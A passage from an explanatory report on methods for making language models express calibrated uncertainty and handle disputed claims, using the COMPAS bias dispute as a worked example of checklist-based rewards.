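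These methods train a model to state a number, and a model with accurate numbers could still write overconfident prose. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) trains the wording directly, using hedges that match the model's internal confidence. The method doesn't require information about which answers are right. It greatly reduced the gap between wording and confidence in several models without making them less accurate. According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), the reward-based method in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) also narrows this gap.

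Such training would not correct a model that is sure of the popular version.

### Prompting a model to hedge

Training takes time and access to the model, while anyone can change a prompt. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude write system prompts that describe the model as highly aware of its own uncertainty and include examples of hedging language. To find out which part helped, they also tried prompts with the examples alone. On one set of factual questions, with the prompts that GPT-4o wrote, the faithfulness scores were:

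| Model | Simple request to express uncertainty | Examples of hedging added | Description of self-awareness also added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Liu and colleagues call the description of self-awareness crucial, but in three of the four models the examples of hedging account for most of the improvement. No score is above 0.75, which a model could reach by hedging everything by half. The prompts may therefore have made the models hedge more in general, as well as in the right places. Human judges preferred the resulting answers to those from the simple request 83% of the time, which suggests that the added hedging didn't annoy them.

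Gani and colleagues found that the same kind of prompt barely changed reasoning models' faithfulness scores, although it made their answers more accurate.

Methods that improve the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy can make its wording less faithful. Liu and colleagues combined three such methods with the simple request, and two of them lowered GPT-4o mini's faithfulness score on the same factual questions from 0.57 to 0.13 and 0.21. Developers who have fixed a model's confidence calibration therefore still need to test its wording.

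### Rewriting the answer afterwards

A developer can also leave the model alone and edit what it writes. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, do this in four steps:

1. Several language models read an answer and estimate how confident it would sound to different readers.
2. A formula fitted to earlier answers converts this into how confident the answer ought to sound, given how often similar-sounding answers were right.
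3. The program looks up hedging phrases that readers would associate with the new level of confidence.
4. Another model rewrites the answer using those phrases.

If answers that sound 95% certain are right only 70% of the time, for example, the program replaces a flat statement with one that sounds about 70% certain. Yeh and colleagues treat the certainty a phrase conveys as a range of probabilities, because readers interpret "likely" differently. In tests on three sets of questions and five models, the method reduced calibration error by up to 58%.

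They also report an improvement of up to 66% in "faithfulness", but they use the word differently. Their measure compares how confident an answer sounds with whether it is right, and need not involve the model's internal confidence.

This method can adjust how strongly an answer states a claim, but it can't add information the answer left out. It could at best change "COMPAS is biased against Black defendants" to "COMPAS is probably biased against Black defendants", which sounds more careful but still omits Northpointe's reply, the error in the data and the disagreement about what counts as bias.

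### Removing an outdated claim

If a model repeats a discredited claim, a developer might try to delete the claim, which researchers call unlearning. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* tested unlearning on claims from papers in computer science and medicine and from 91 papers that journals had retracted. For each claim, the researchers wrote differently worded questions and divided them into two sets. They trained a model to stop giving the original answers to one set, then tested it on both. If the model had lost the claim itself, it should have stopped giving the original answers to both sets.

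When OLMo-3-7B was trained with a common method to forget certain answers, it mostly lost only those answers. On the retracted papers, its share of original answers fell from 88% to 45% on the set used in training, but only from 85% to 78% on the other set. On the computer science papers, it fell from 94% to 58% on the set used in training and from 89% to 88% on the other.

Another method, applied to Llama-3-8B, did remove more. It cut the share of original answers about retracted papers from 85% to 33% on the set used in training and from 76% to 13% on the other. But the model's score on a broad test of knowledge also fell, from 65% to 51%, so it had lost much that it should have kept.

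Even perfect unlearning would be the wrong method for a disputed case, because a model needs information about both the popular version and what is wrong with it to explain a correction. If unlearning removed the "homemaker" analogy, the model could not explain to a student why researchers criticised it.

### A dispute has no answer key

The rewards above require somebody to mark each answer right or wrong. Tan and colleagues explicitly assume that every question has a well-defined set of correct answers. "Is COMPAS biased?" has no such set, because the answer depends on which measure of bias one accepts.

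Researchers who work with conflicting sources face the same difficulty. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) measures how often a model reaches the truth when its documents conflict, but it excludes conflicting opinions because the measure needs a single correct conclusion. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) comes closer to what a model that searches the web needs, although all its questions have known answers too. It gives the model the same question with different selections of the evidence and trains its confidence to match how often it succeeds with each selection. A model trained this way might learn to be less sure when it has found only ProPublica's story.

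One proposal is to train models on the disagreement itself. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) describes an argument that calibration error has no clear meaning when the people who label the data truly disagree, and adds measures that compare the model with the full spread of their judgements. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that the spread is the correct answer in such cases. If 60 of 100 experts called COMPAS biased, a model should learn to predict that split instead of the majority view.

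This would stop a model from presenting the majority view as unanimous. But a user wouldn't learn from the proportions why the experts disagree, and a different panel might split differently. Some of the experts might also agree on all the figures and disagree only about what "biased" means.

### Splitting the COMPAS dispute into claims

A developer can get around the missing answer key by rewarding statements about the dispute instead of a verdict on it. Nobody can mark "COMPAS is biased" right or wrong without taking a side, but anyone can check what ProPublica reported and how Northpointe replied. A checklist for the case might contain five claims:

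| Claim | What a grader can check it against |
|---|---|
| ProPublica reported false positive rates of 44.9% for Black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants in Broward County. | ProPublica's analysis |
| Northpointe replied that predictive parity held. | Northpointe's reply |
| Barenstein found an error in the data; correcting it lowers the share of high-risk labels that were right to 55% and 49%, and leaves the false positive rates unchanged. | Barenstein's paper |
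| If base rates differ, a score that raises some false alarms cannot have both predictive parity and equal error rates. | Chouldechova's proof |
| Scholars disagree about whether unequal error rates make a score unfair. | Published arguments on each side |

The last claim describes the state of the evidence, so a model can state it with full confidence.

The developer could then apply Damani's formula to each claim on the list. A correct statement made with full confidence would earn 1 point, a false one made with full confidence would cost 1 point, and an omission would earn nothing:

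| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| "COMPAS is biased against Black defendants." | 0 |
| "This finding is debated and should be treated with caution." | 0 |
| ProPublica's figures alone | 1 |
| All the claims except Barenstein's correction | 4 |
| All five claims, but with invented figures for the correction | 3 |
| The same invented figures, stated with 30% confidence | 3.91 |
| All five claims, correct | 5 |

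The popular version and the vague hedge both score zero. Confidently inventing the corrected figures is worse than leaving them out. A model that only faintly remembers the figures loses little by giving them if it also expresses its doubt. If the grader gave partial credit for mentioning the correction without figures, the model would do better still to do that.

Part of this already exists. Tan and colleagues mention a method that gives each sentence of a long answer a confidence score, then rewards that score according to whether a judge finds the sentence correct. Nobody seems to have combined this method with a checklist for disputed cases, so the combination's effects on a real model are unknown, and several things could go wrong.

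#### The choice of claims

Whoever writes the checklist decides what a good answer contains, so the list can be slanted even if every statement on it is true. Northpointe's supporters might omit the false positive rates, and ProPublica's might omit predictive parity. In 2018, both groups would have omitted the error in the data, because nobody had reported it yet.

A developer could reduce this risk by asking people on each side to approve the description of their position and publishing the lists so that others can object. Somebody would still have to decide whether an argument such as Hedden's belongs on a short list, and to update the list when new work appears.

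The developer also can't simply reward every true sentence of the form "A reported X", because such a sentence can still mislead. "Hubert Dreyfus wrote that the Army's network had learned to recognize the weather" is true, but it leaves the reader believing the tank story. The checklist for that case would have to include that nobody has found an original source, and a model that left this out should not get a good score for accurate attribution.

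#### Graders who believe the popular version

Developers would probably use language models as graders, because people are too slow and expensive to check millions of answers. These graders would have been trained on much the same text as the model they grade. A grader whose training text didn't include Barenstein's paper might mark a correct account of it as fabricated.

The scoring rule rewards a model for stating the probability that the grader will accept a claim, which equals the probability that the claim is true only if the grader is reliable. Suppose a model is rightly 95% sure of Barenstein's correction, but the grader accepts it only 20% of the time. Stating 95% confidence would earn −0.52 points on average, leaving the correction out would earn 0, and stating 20% confidence would earn 0.04. The model would therefore learn to express doubt about a correction it had good reason to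 believe.

Giving the grader the relevant passages from the original documents should help, because it could then compare two texts instead of relying on memory. The developer should also test the grader on true claims that contradict the popular version, and check experts' claims before adding them to a checklist. Specialists have mistakenly written that Northpointe replied with calibration, and a checklist that repeated this error would penalise the models that got it right.

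#### Length

Under Damani's formula, a claim with any chance of being right has a positive expected reward if the model states its confidence accurately. A claim with a 30% chance earns 0.09 points on average, so ten such guesses earn almost as much as one certain fact. If the developer added up the rewards for every claim in an answer, the model would learn to write long lists of possibilities.

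Counting only the claims on the checklist removes most of this incentive. The developer could also subtract 0.25 points for each claim the model makes. A claim would then be worth including only if *p*² is more than 0.25, which means the model's confidence in it is above 50%.

The earlier sample answer on COMPAS covers all five claims in about 170 words, so a complete answer need not be long. For users who want only one sentence, a developer could use a shorter checklist, perhaps with only ProPublica's finding, Northpointe's reply and the open question. Any checklist for short answers will leave out something a specialist would want.

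#### Hedging on settled matters

A model trained mainly on disputes might learn to write "scholars disagree" about everything. Proper scoring rules penalise excessive doubt only slightly. A model that is 99% sure of a fact but states 70% confidence has an expected score of 0.90, instead of the 0.98 it would have if it stated 99%. If human raters like a cautious tone for other reasons, their preference could outweigh this small loss. The reasoning models that Gani and colleagues tested show that a doubtful style can spread without reflecting real doubt.

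Tan and colleagues describe some safe rewards that penalise underconfidence more heavily than overconfidence, and others that do the reverse. In their experiments, models tended to err in the direction the reward penalised less. A developer who wanted firmer answers could choose a reward that penalises underconfidence more, but would have to accept somewhat more overconfidence elsewhere.

A more direct remedy is to include settled questions in the training. For instance, the checklist for a question about whether climate change is happening would mark "scientists are evenly divided" as false. The developer should then test the model on both settled and disputed questions, because it could improve on one kind by getting worse on the other, as happened with the methods for correcting users' false assumptions. Madras and colleagues designed their tests of hedging to cover both settled and controversial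 topics, and to count both disclaimers and hedging words. Such counts would detect needless doubt about climate change fairly well.

### Developers' written rules

Some developers also publish rules for their models' behavior and use them in training. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should be calibrated, open about its confidence and not deliberately vague. It should give balanced information on contested questions but speak plainly where the evidence is clear. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should similarly express uncertainty when it could affect what a user does. They should also describe the significant views on a subject fairly and make clear how much evidence supports each.

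The first Model Spec, from 2024, also ranked the possible responses to a question. A confident right answer was best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Damani's formula produces the same order. With 50% confidence for the hedged answers and 0 points for no answer, the rewards are 1, 0.75, 0, −0.25 and −1. Like the formula, the ranking applies only to questions that have a right answer.

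The provisions on contested questions go further than any scoring rule, because they distinguish disputes from settled matters. But they are so general that a model could follow them and still give a poor answer about COMPAS. For example, "Both sides were right" is balanced but omits the error in the data. A checklist could help a grader apply these provisions to a particular case.

The rules themselves are not evidence that models follow them. The closest experiments tested instructions in a prompt, with mixed results. Liu and colleagues' prompts changed how older models worded their answers but did little for the reasoning models that Gani and colleagues tested. Detailed rules in the *ConflictScore* experiments about attributing claims and pointing out conflicts barely changed the share of conflicted claims in models' reports. Training a model on a rule could have a stronger effect than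 putting it in a prompt, as rewards did in Damani's experiment.

A developer could test the effect of the passages on calibration and contested questions by training two copies of a model, one with the passages and one without, and asking both about COMPAS and the other five cases. Outsiders cannot run that experiment on a commercial model, but they can compare a company's models from before and after it changed its rules. The newer model will usually also differ in its data, size and other training.
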